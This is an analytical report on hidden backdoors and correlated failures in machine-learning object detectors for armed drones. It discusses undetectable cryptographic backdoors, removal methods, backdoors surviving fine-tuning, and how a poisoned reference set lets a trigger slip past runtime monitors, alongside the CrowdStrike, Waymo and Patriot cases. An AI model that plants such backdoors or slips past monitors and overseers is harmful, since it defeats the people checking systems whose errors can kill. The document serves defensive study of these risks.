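Some backdoors may leave no traces that any practical scanner could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors, proves this under the standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. Much of the internet's security relies on similar assumptions.

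"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let *M*₀ be a model from honest training, *M*₁ a model with the backdoor, and *T* any efficient test that answers "clean" or "poisoned". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

| P(*T* calls *M*₀ poisoned) − P(*T* calls *M*₁ poisoned) |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses longer secret keys. Every efficient scanner would then have a ROC-AUC of almost exactly 0.5. The definition does not make the wrong output invisible. Anyone who happens to see the trigger in use can see the model fail.

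The paper has separate results for reviewers who can only run the model and for those who can also read it. The first result applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its output only when the input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to trigger the failure. A reviewer who can read the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

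The second result holds even if the reviewer has the architecture, the weights and all the training data. It covers a narrower class of models, which learn over random features. In a simple model of this type, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker tampers with the random numbers but uses the prescribed data and training algorithm, so a data audit would find nothing wrong. A buyer could defeat this particular attack by choosing the random numbers and repeating the training.

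Neither result shows that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in the truck-hunting drone and then trigger it with paint. Modern object detectors train all their layers, so the second result does not cover them. The first covers them in principle, but the attacker would have to get a valid signature into the input. That is easy with a digital file and much harder with a roof marking, whose pixel values change with distance, light and angle. The theorem does show that, if its assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every possible backdoor in every type of model. TrojAI's high scores do not contradict this because its backdoors were not built this way.

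### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The method depends on a known pattern in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer *f* is a linear function of the input, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). To get the answer for a suspicious input *x*, the user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts:

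*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

Each of the two questions looks like a random input on its own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The user can reduce that error rate by repeating the process and taking the median, but never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees of this type without needing access to the model's code or parameters. But the guarantees hold only if the correct labels follow a suitable rule, and nobody knows of one for photographs. For example, if we add random pixels to a picture of a truck, we have no way to subtract that noise from the label "truck".

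TrojAI's teams therefore relied on methods without such guarantees. One method, selective amnesia, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels until the model loses both its ability to do its normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled images to restore that ability. Another method, pruning, deletes neurons that seem to be part of the backdoor.

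The programme scored removal by fidelity:

F = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀,

where *S* is the attack success rate, *A* is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and clean accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, F is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

On image classifiers, a simple pruning method scored only 0.52. After pruning, the triggers still worked on 24 per cent of images, and models that had been clean from the start were only 51 per cent accurate. The best method that Reese and colleagues describe corrects the network's internal signals as the network runs, using 300 reference images for comparison. It reduced the attack success rate to 7 per cent and kept clean accuracy at 96 per cent or more. They give its fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. In a separate experiment, the attack success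 rate was 18 per cent with reference images from the same domain as the model's task and 29 per cent with images from other domains. For a drone, the developer would need reference images that match the place where it will fly.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because repairs can damage normal performance and defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. TrojAI's evaluators could calculate *S*₁ because they had planted the triggers themselves, but a defender who hasn't found the trigger can't measure how often it still works. A lower scanner score after the repair might mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the scanner can no longer detect it.

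Discarding the model and training a new one avoids that uncertainty. Reese and colleagues consider this impractical for many large models, but an object detector with 3 million parameters takes little compute to train again. The new model will be free of the backdoor only if the developer also replaces whatever introduced it, whether the images, the pretrained network or the training software.

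## How one flaw becomes a failure of many units

If inspection misses a flaw in the truck-hunting drone's object detector, every drone that loads the same weights has the flaw too. Whether the drones then fail together is a separate matter. People who say that a flaw "spreads" through a fleet could mean any of three things:

- copying, in which many units contain the same flaw because they run the same model, or models with a common ancestor
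- joint exposure, in which many units meet the condition that triggers the flaw at the same time
- passing on, in which one unit makes an error and sends it to others, for example through a shared map of targets

If drones have copies of the same flaw but do not meet the triggering input together, they fail one at a time, in different places and on different days. A drone can also pass its error to others whose own models are sound. A common-mode failure, in which several units fail from one shared cause, therefore requires either a copied flaw and joint exposure to the input, or an error passed from one unit to others.

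### One hundred drones

Suppose a mission uses 100 drones and each of them fails on 1 per cent of missions. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail is

P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones from 100. At the other extreme, all the failures have one cause, and the drones always meet it together.

| | All failures independent | One failure in ten from a shared cause | All failures from a shared cause |
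|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones that fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missions with no failure | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Missions on which ten or more fail | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The average loss is one drone per mission in every column, so a commander cannot tell from the failure rate per drone which column applies. An attack that needs 91 of its 100 drones will practically never fall short if failures are independent, but will do so on one mission in 100 if they all share a cause. Sending 200 drones would not help in that case.

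A shared cause can account for most of the risk of many drones failing together, even if it causes few individual failures. If only one failure in 1,000 came from the shared cause, all 100 drones would fail together once in 100,000 missions, about 130 times as often as ten or more would fail together by chance.

A shared flaw is also harder to find in trials. After 50 missions of 100 drones each without a failure, a programme office could count 5,000 clean flights and use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.06 per cent on the failure rate. But if the drones on each mission always meet the same conditions, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is 6 per cent. A shared flaw that appears on 1 per cent of missions has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 50. If drones instead failed independently at the same rate, a failure would almost certainly occur within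 the first few missions.

Whether systems fail one at a time or all at once matters most when the failure is an attack on the wrong target. If one drone attacks a bus, its unit can ground the rest, but there is no time to do that when 100 drones make the same error within a minute.

### Bearings, routes and shared tracks

The narrower a trigger is, the less likely several units are to encounter it at once. If 100 drones view a truck from random directions above the ground, there is a 6 per cent chance that at least one is inside the running example's 2-degree cone, and only a 0.2 per cent chance that two or more are.

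This protection disappears if the drones all fly the same route. A planner may choose a single route for good reason, such as a gap in the enemy's air defences, but if that route takes the first drone through the cone, it takes the others through as well. With five seconds between drones, the last of 100 arrives about eight minutes after the first. A painted marking will still be there, but glint will have moved by about 2 degrees, half the width of the cone, so some of the later drones may miss it.

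Drones that fly side by side can also encounter a narrow trigger at the same time. Trucks in a convoy on a straight road all face the same way, so if each roof has the same marking, the cones all point in the same direction. Drones that approach in parallel, one to each truck, could then all be inside a cone at once.

One drone's error can spread to the whole fleet. Suppose the trigger makes the object detector label a bus "truck", and the drone that sees it adds the bus to the fleet's shared target map. If the other drones attack any target on the map, the fleet will attack the bus whenever at least one drone is inside the cone. The chance of this is 0.06 per cent for a single drone, but about 6 per cent for 100 drones in random directions.

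If the trigger instead hides a truck from one drone, sharing corrects the error, because the other 99 see the truck and put it on the map. The truck stays hidden only if every drone is inside the cone. Which errors spread therefore depends on the rule for combining reports. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three such rules for systems that combine several models or cameras. The affirmative rule keeps an object if any one of them reports it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. The affirmative rule recovers missed trucks well but rejects false ones poorly, and the unanimous rule does the reverse.

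No rule can recover an object that every model gets wrong. Nagao and Machida put limits on what any voting rule can achieve:

share that all get right ≤ reliability ≤ share that at least one gets right.

In one example, two models process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. Depending on the voting rule, the system can get one or two of the three right, but not all three. If 100 drones run the same model and observe from inside the cone, the lower and upper limits are the same, so voting has no effect.

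Software can also count relayed reports as independent confirmation. Suppose one observation makes a vehicle 20 times as likely to be a truck as a bus. Three independent observations would make it 8,000 times as likely (20³). If the first drone is wrong and two others repeat its report, software that counts three observations will calculate those same odds from a single mistake. Designers can prevent this by recording which drone made each observation.

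### How models inherit a flaw

Drones of one type usually run identical weights, so a flaw in one drone's model is present in the others. A flaw can also pass between types if their developers started from the same pretrained model. Ma and colleagues tested this with their T-shirt backdoor. They took a CenterNet model that already contained the backdoor and could detect 20 kinds of object, then retrained it on clean images, as an unsuspecting user might, to detect elephants and stop signs as well. They first adjusted only some of its layers and then all of them.

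The shirt hid its wearer in an average of 99 per cent of frames before the retraining and 79 per cent afterwards. The inherited trigger seems to work less well at a distance. The rate stayed at 100 per cent in the four videos filmed from within about two metres, but fell to between 53 and 95 per cent in the other twelve, where people were up to 5 to 10 metres away. Accuracy on the original 20 kinds of object held up well, so the user would have had no warning. The experiment covers one design and one rather mild change to the task.

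Backdoors often do not survive larger changes to a model. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) planted several older kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and then fine-tuned the classifiers into object detectors. In most cases the attack success rate dropped to almost zero, probably because turning a classifier into a detector involves replacing its output layers, which had linked the trigger to the wrong label.

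Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on its type. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) started with models that recognised German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned images faded slowly, and one that the attacker had written into the weights by hand vanished after a single pass through the new images. A backdoor in the network's architecture remained, as one would expect because fine-tuning changes only the weights, though the wrong label it produced sometimes changed. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has either removed an inherited backdoor or left it in place.

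Models that share no weights can still acquire the same flaw if their developers train them on the same images, though whether they do depends on their design. Ma and colleagues' poisoned images had little effect on Faster R-CNN overall, with the shirt hiding its wearer in an average of 14 per cent of frames. The figure was below 12 per cent in 14 of the 16 videos counted, but it reached 81 and 89 per cent in two videos from the entrance to an underground car park, where YOLOv3 failed in every frame. In a fleet split evenly between the two designs, about half the drones would still have detected the wearer in most scenes, but nearly all would have missed the wearer in those two.

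Retraining on pooled data can copy one drone's error into every drone's model. Suppose the drones send their images home and software labels them automatically. The bus that one drone called a "truck" then enters the training set as a truck, and the next update spreads the mistake to every drone. In federated learning, units train locally and send in their models instead of their images, and a server merges the models into one. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the earlier version of Ma's study, notes that a single malicious participant could send in a model with a backdoor, but does not test this. Pooling also has a benefit, since a failure that one drone records can lead to a repair for all of them.

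### Programs written separately

An obvious remedy is to give the drones different models, in the hope that a condition that makes one fail will not make another fail. Software engineers had the same hope in the 1970s and 1980s for N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote of the versions' outputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. All 27 versions passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on the same million random cases. Six versions never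 failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Three or more versions failed together on 704 cases, compared with less than one expected under independence. Eight versions failed at once on two cases.

The students had not copied from each other, as far as anyone could tell, and versions from both universities shared faults. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times,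 and the first failed in all 37 of those cases.

Diversity still reduced failures in the experiment, although the results are often read as a verdict against it. The published counts imply that a vote among three versions, averaged over every possible trio, would have failed on about 37 cases in a million, compared with 702 for an average single version. Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, but if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had written that the finding might not extend to other programs.

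Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained why separate work does not guarantee separate failures. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on input *x*. The chance that one randomly chosen version fails is the average of θ over the inputs. The chance that two both fail is

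average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. This requires the variance to be zero, meaning that every input is equally likely to make a version fail.

Suppose that 2 per cent of conditions are hard and cause half of all possible object detectors to fail, while the rest cause none to fail. Any one detector then fails 1 per cent of the time. Two detectors fail together 0.5 per cent of the time (0.02 × 0.5²), which is 50 times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three detectors fails 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single detector. If the hard conditions caused more than half of all detectors to fail, adding detectors to the vote would make it fail more often.

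*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* later extended this theory to versions built with deliberately different development methods, which can be less likely to fail together than versions that are only built separately. The gain is greatest when the conditions that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A second camera model trained on the same aerial images is probably not different enough to provide this benefit.

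Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testers also can't confirm independence directly when failures are very rare. Suppose two models each fail on 3 looks in 100,000. If their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in a billion looks. By the rule of three, testers would need over three billion looks without a joint failure to support that figure.

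### Shared errors in vision models

Vision models are more likely to fail alike because their developers often use the same public images and similar network designs. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found strongly correlated errors between two neural networks on a standard set of small images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concluded that designers can't assume networks fail independently, even when they use different sources of data. Its findings do not directly cover sensors as different as cameras and radar, whose errors may well be less correlated.

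Running the same model twice adds very little, because both runs often make the same mistake. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models that handle both images and text had to follow paths through a picture and give a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, that could hardly happen by chance.

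A different model is a better check than a second call to the same model, but it is far from independent. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how often a second opinion disagreed with GPT-6.1 when GPT-6.1 was wrong. In this small sample of 23 errors, a second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 4, and a call to another model exposed 14. On the other nine, the second model gave answers too close to the wrong ones to raise an alarm.

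*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models were confident of the same wrong answer. The examples are hand-picked illustrations, so they show that such agreement happens but not how often.

More accurate models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of tests and 60 per cent on another. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. If the same is true of object detectors, two excellent ones would seldom fail, but a large share of their failures would occur on the same inputs.

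People seem to make different mistakes from machines. Researchers measure this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two observers "agree" on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they agree on 82 per cent of pictures by chance, and an observed agreement of 91 per cent gives a κ of 0.5. Between people and vision models, *LAION-C* (2025) found values from 0.15 to 0.45. A supervisor who looks at the drone's picture may therefore catch errors that a second model would repeat, but one who sees only the boxes and labels has no such advantage.

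### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest common-mode failures on record with a configuration file. Its Falcon software runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), in a version released in February 2024, one part of the program expected 21 input values but another part supplied only 20.

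The flaw stayed hidden because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program did not need to read the missing value. The first configuration files sent to customers also had a wildcard there. On 19 July the company sent a file that required a specific match in the 21st field. Each computer that loaded it tried to read a value that did not exist, and crashed.

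The condition had a probability of zero in the tests and in the first months of use, then suddenly became certain. The flawed software had been copied months earlier, and the new file exposed the copies to the condition together. A check can't reveal a false assumption that it shares with the system it examines. The program that checked such files before release also assumed that there would be 21 values, so it did not catch the problem.

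The file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it crashed about 8.5 million computers in that time, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online. The company had sent the file to everyone at once and has since introduced staged releases.

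This sequence could happen in any fleet that receives common updates, including a fleet of weapons. An armed force might send its drones a new list of permitted targets without changing their software, and the list could make the software use a label that no earlier mission had needed. Directive 3000.09 requires retesting when the system changes, but a military unit could easily regard a new target list as ordinary use.

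The weapon case is worse in that the failure is harder to notice. CrowdStrike could withdraw the file quickly because the crashed computers were obvious. Drones that label buses as trucks keep flying normally, and nobody can withdraw a munition that has already struck. But many weapons spend long periods disconnected, so both a bad update and its repair would reach them more slowly.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

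A fleet can also fail together even when each unit behaves reasonably. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

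Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and occasionally to ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But so many cars asked for help that the remote workers fell behind.

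A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and the staff can answer 1,500 requests an hour, twice what they need. If a power cut makes each car ask twice an hour, 3,000 requests arrive every hour and half of them go unanswered. After an hour, a car that asks for help has to wait another hour for its turn. (These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.)

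Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault (Fortune, 2025). Waymo nevertheless announced a software update for the whole fleet. Both responses make sense, because a request for help is harmless from one car but a problem when hundreds of cars send one at once. Testing a single car at a dark junction, however many times, would not have revealed this problem.

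The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the event that made the cars need help also threatened their means of getting it. An opponent could deliberately create the same problem for a fleet of armed drones, using smoke to make their object detectors unsure and jamming to cut the link to their operators. If the drones are programmed to hold fire when no operator answers, the opponent has stopped the attack, but if they are programmed to carry on, the whole fleet loses the human check on doubtful targets at the same moment.

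## Limiting the harm from failures that tests have not found

The truck-hunting drone may enter service with flaws that no test, search or inspection has found. Its developers and users can still add safeguards that stop a wrong label from leading to an attack, or that limit how many attacks go wrong before somebody intervenes. Every safeguard misses some kinds of hidden failure, and each one takes time, adds radio traffic or makes the drone less effective in combat.

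### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the object detector and checks whether each image resembles those it learned from. One common design uses the network's features, the numbers that its middle layers produce for an image. For a new image *x*, the monitor computes

*d*(*x*) = distance from the features of *x* to the nearest features in a set of reference images,

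and raises an alarm if *d*(*x*) is above a threshold. The drone can then hold fire or ask its operator. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 already had a rule that such an alarm could serve. As Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe it, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should ask for more input or break off.

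Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. At 30 frames a second, the other 5 per cent would cause an average of 1.5 false alarms every second. Suppose instead that the monitor judges whole vehicles, and that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones and catches 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. These rates are only illustrative. Rates measured on civilian pictures are a poor guide to military use, because telling a truck from a plate of food is much easier than telling it from a slightly different truck. If one vehicle in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 vehicles will produce 60 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. A drone that holds fire at every alarm gives up one legitimate attack in 20. If it asks a person each time, the requests can pile up as they did for Waymo's taxis.

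A monitor is most useful against conditions that look different overall, such as snow or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. It is much weaker against a failure in the running example's 2-degree cone, where nearly everything in the picture is ordinary. A backdoor can defeat it completely if the developers use the poisoned training images as their reference set, because the trigger will then count as familiar. They can avoid this by collecting reference images from a separate source, but the monitor still has to detect a marking that may be two pixels long.

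### A second look from another direction

Suppose a marking on a bus makes the object detector label it "truck", but only from inside a 2-degree cone. A drone that crosses the cone gets 21 wrong frames, so a tracker that accepts any label appearing in three of five frames would accept "truck". If the tracker instead required the label in most frames over 10 seconds, it would not accept "truck", because only 21 of the 300 frames would be wrong.

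The longer rule fails if the drone flies straight at the parked bus, because the viewing direction never changes and the drone can stay inside the cone for the whole approach. Ten seconds of agreement then provide little more evidence than one frame. To get independent evidence, the drone has to turn aside, or another drone has to view the bus from a different direction.

Two directions inside a cone of half-angle θ are at most 2θ apart, so if two views differ by more than 2θ, at least one of them is outside the cone. The table shows how far a drone flying at 20 metres per second has to travel around a target 200 metres away to get such a second view.

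| Half-angle of the cone | Separation needed | Distance flown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 4° | 14 m | 0.7 s |
| 10° | 20° | 70 m | 3.5 s |
| 30° | 60° | 209 m | 10 s |
| 45° | 90° | 314 m | 16 s |

A narrow trigger is therefore easy to expose. But the separation is the angle between the two lines of sight, which can be much smaller than the change in compass bearing. A drone circling almost overhead, at an elevation of 80 degrees, has to change its bearing by 23 degrees to move its line of sight by 4 degrees.

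A second view does not help if the trigger works from every side, because two drones with the same weights would make the same error. A wet roof looks wet from any direction above it, and Ma and colleagues' T-shirt hid its wearer from the detector in nearly every frame in which the bear was visible. An image taken from too far away to show the marking will not trigger the error, but it may also lack the detail needed to distinguish a bus from a truck.

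The software also needs a rule for when the two views disagree. If both views have to confirm a truck before the drone attacks, and each does so 94 per cent of the time, the drone will attack 88 per cent of real trucks. This protects the bus, but it makes it easier for an opponent to hide a truck, because a trigger that works from one side is now enough.

Other sensors can catch some triggers that work from every direction. Paint that fools a camera may not change a vehicle's heat or radar echo. But the second sensor has to check the same fact as the first. A radar that confirms there is a large vehicle adds no evidence that the vehicle is a truck. Extra sensors also add weight and cost, and comparing reports from several drones requires a working radio link.

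### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces rely on human supervision more than any other safeguard, and the best-documented case of supervision failing involves the Patriot air defence system. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires guided missiles at them. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado, which the system classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F-18, which it classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide.

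*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a safeguard that commanders added after the first shootdown. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18 while searching for one. The safeguard had depended on one officer remembering, under pressure, that the system would fire automatically once the launchers were ready.

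The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units. It pointed out that with millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, even failures of very low probability could lead to shootdowns. If every unit had observed every flight, Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft would amount to less than one per million observations. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 3.7 million error-free observations to show that the rate was no higher than that. Yet the same two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the occasions on which American Patriots fired, so a programme office could honestly report either a very low failure rate or a high one.

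The board also found that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems could not reliably match their tracks of the same object, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Operators had learned to trust the software, but trusting it suited heavy missile attacks better than conditions with over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. SpaceNews reported that a spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, said the report showed the system had performed as designed, which is compatible with the board's criticism because that was largely about the design.

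Testing could reveal both the interference and the misclassification. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a review of the shootdowns, found that earlier operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody had tested whether they could. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and control.

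For 12 years, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had also weakened, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### An assumption that programmes seldom test

Patriot is an old system, but the assumption that a person will catch the machine's errors is still common. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2024 conference session on military AI at which David Helmer of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory said that many programmes make this assumption without effectively testing it. These programmes often also ignore the opposite error, in which a person overrides a machine that was right.

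Both errors fit into a simple formula. If the machine is right with probability *R*, the person corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct outputs, the two together are right with probability

*R*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *R*)*c*.

If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and its supervisor corrects a tenth of its errors but overrides 1 per cent of its correct outputs, the two together are right 94.6 per cent of the time, slightly less than the machine alone. A machine that is right only 90 per cent of the time reaches 96.1 per cent if its supervisor corrects 70 per cent of its errors and still overrides 1 per cent of its correct outputs. Helmer and colleagues make a similar comparison without figures, and note that measuring this trade-off is an open problem.

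The main obstacle to testing supervisors is the small number of participants. A test team can run an object detector on a million images, but for most systems it can recruit tens of people at best. If 40 supervisors each face one staged error and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be 7 per cent. Giving each supervisor many staged errors would produce more data, but they would learn to expect errors. The general who commissioned Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and in the field an error may come after months without one.

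A realistic test would therefore hide very few errors in long, dull shifts, which makes it slow and expensive to run. It should also give supervisors the same display they will have in the field, whether that is the full picture or only boxes and labels. Helmer wants such tests earlier in development, while the design is still easy to change, and says no validated simulation of human operators can yet replace these tests.

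Better training helps, but it has limits. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley writes that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system for long periods.

### Smaller operating envelopes

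A commander can limit who a failure might hurt without knowing what triggers it. If the drone flies only where there are no buses, it cannot attack a bus, whatever is wrong with its object detector. A geofence that keeps the drone inside the permitted area is also much easier to verify than a neural network. Limits on flight time and on the number of attacks restrict how much damage a drone can do before anyone reviews its actions.

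Armed forces have long relied on such limits. Autonomous weapons have mostly attacked missiles, radars and warships, generally with no civilians nearby and often under human supervision, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The committee warns that these limits are loosening.

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The restriction would remove that danger because a bus would never be a permitted target, but it would not help if the object detector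 labelled the bus a tank. Patriot crews were defending against missiles, which are military by nature, but the software classified two aircraft as missiles. Limits on target types therefore need to be combined with limits on where the weapon can be used.

Restricting an autonomous system also makes it less effective in combat. A drone confined to an empty desert is useless in a town, and an enemy who learns its limits can stay outside them. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without its specific approval. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. No further missiles arrived, which he attributes to luck.

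### Staged fielding, mixed models and withdrawal

In staged fielding, a few units receive a new model first and the rest get it later if nothing goes wrong. In a force of 1,000 drones that each take 100 looks at vehicles a day, ten drones flying the new model for a week would take 7,000 looks. That is enough to expose a frequent fault. Release to a few machines first would have contained the faulty CrowdStrike file, for example. But the running example's condition occurs in only 3 looks out of 100,000, so the ten drones would have a 19 per cent chance of meeting it that week. They would need more than three months to have a 95 per cent chance, whereas the whole force would meet it about three times a day.

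Releasing a new model to a few drones first may not reveal a backdoor, because the opponent who planted it can wait until every drone has the model. A staged release also leaves most drones on the old version for longer, which is dangerous if the update fixes a serious weakness. Sending the first updated drones to several regions, with different vehicles and weather, would at least expose the model to more conditions in the same time.

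Giving different models to different units limits how many units fail together, though earlier evidence shows that separately built models often share errors. The benefit depends on how many working drones the mission needs. Suppose half of 100 drones use one model and half use another, and each model fails in all its drones on 1 per cent of missions, independently of the other. An attack that needs 50 working drones would fail only when both models fail, which happens on one mission in 10,000, compared with one in 100 if all the drones used a single model. An attack that needs 91 would fail when either model fails, on about 2 per cent of missions, which is twice the rate with a single model. The force also has to train, test and maintain two models, so each may get less testing.

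Other units can learn from a failure only if someone recognises and reports it, which is difficult when a munition destroys itself and its target. Even after investigations into crewed aircraft destroyed by a crewed system, the Defense Science Board often lacked enough data to establish the exact causes. Some of the ten Pentagon projects that GAO surveyed might not be monitored at all after fielding.

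Sending evidence from the drone takes bandwidth. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second and 50 kilobytes per frame is 15 megabytes, which takes two minutes to send over a link of one megabit per second. Sending only one frame from each second of video would take four seconds, but could easily miss a trigger that is visible for 0.7 seconds. The transmission may also reveal the drone's position, and an opponent could learn what the trigger is from a leaked report.

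Reports are useful only if they lead to changes. According to Hawley, anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War described Patriot coming close to hitting friendly aircraft, and later tests produced more warnings. The Army still reduced its crews' training and experience afterwards.

Commanders can withdraw a faulty update only if each drone stores a copy of the previous model and can receive the order to return to it. The command channel must be secure, because an intruder could use it to restore an old version with a known weakness. The previous model must also lack the flaw, which is doubtful if both versions came from the same pretrained network. A drone without a radio link will not get the order, so designers could make permission to attack expire every day unless headquarters renews it. However, an enemy could then stop the drones from attacking by jamming the renewals.

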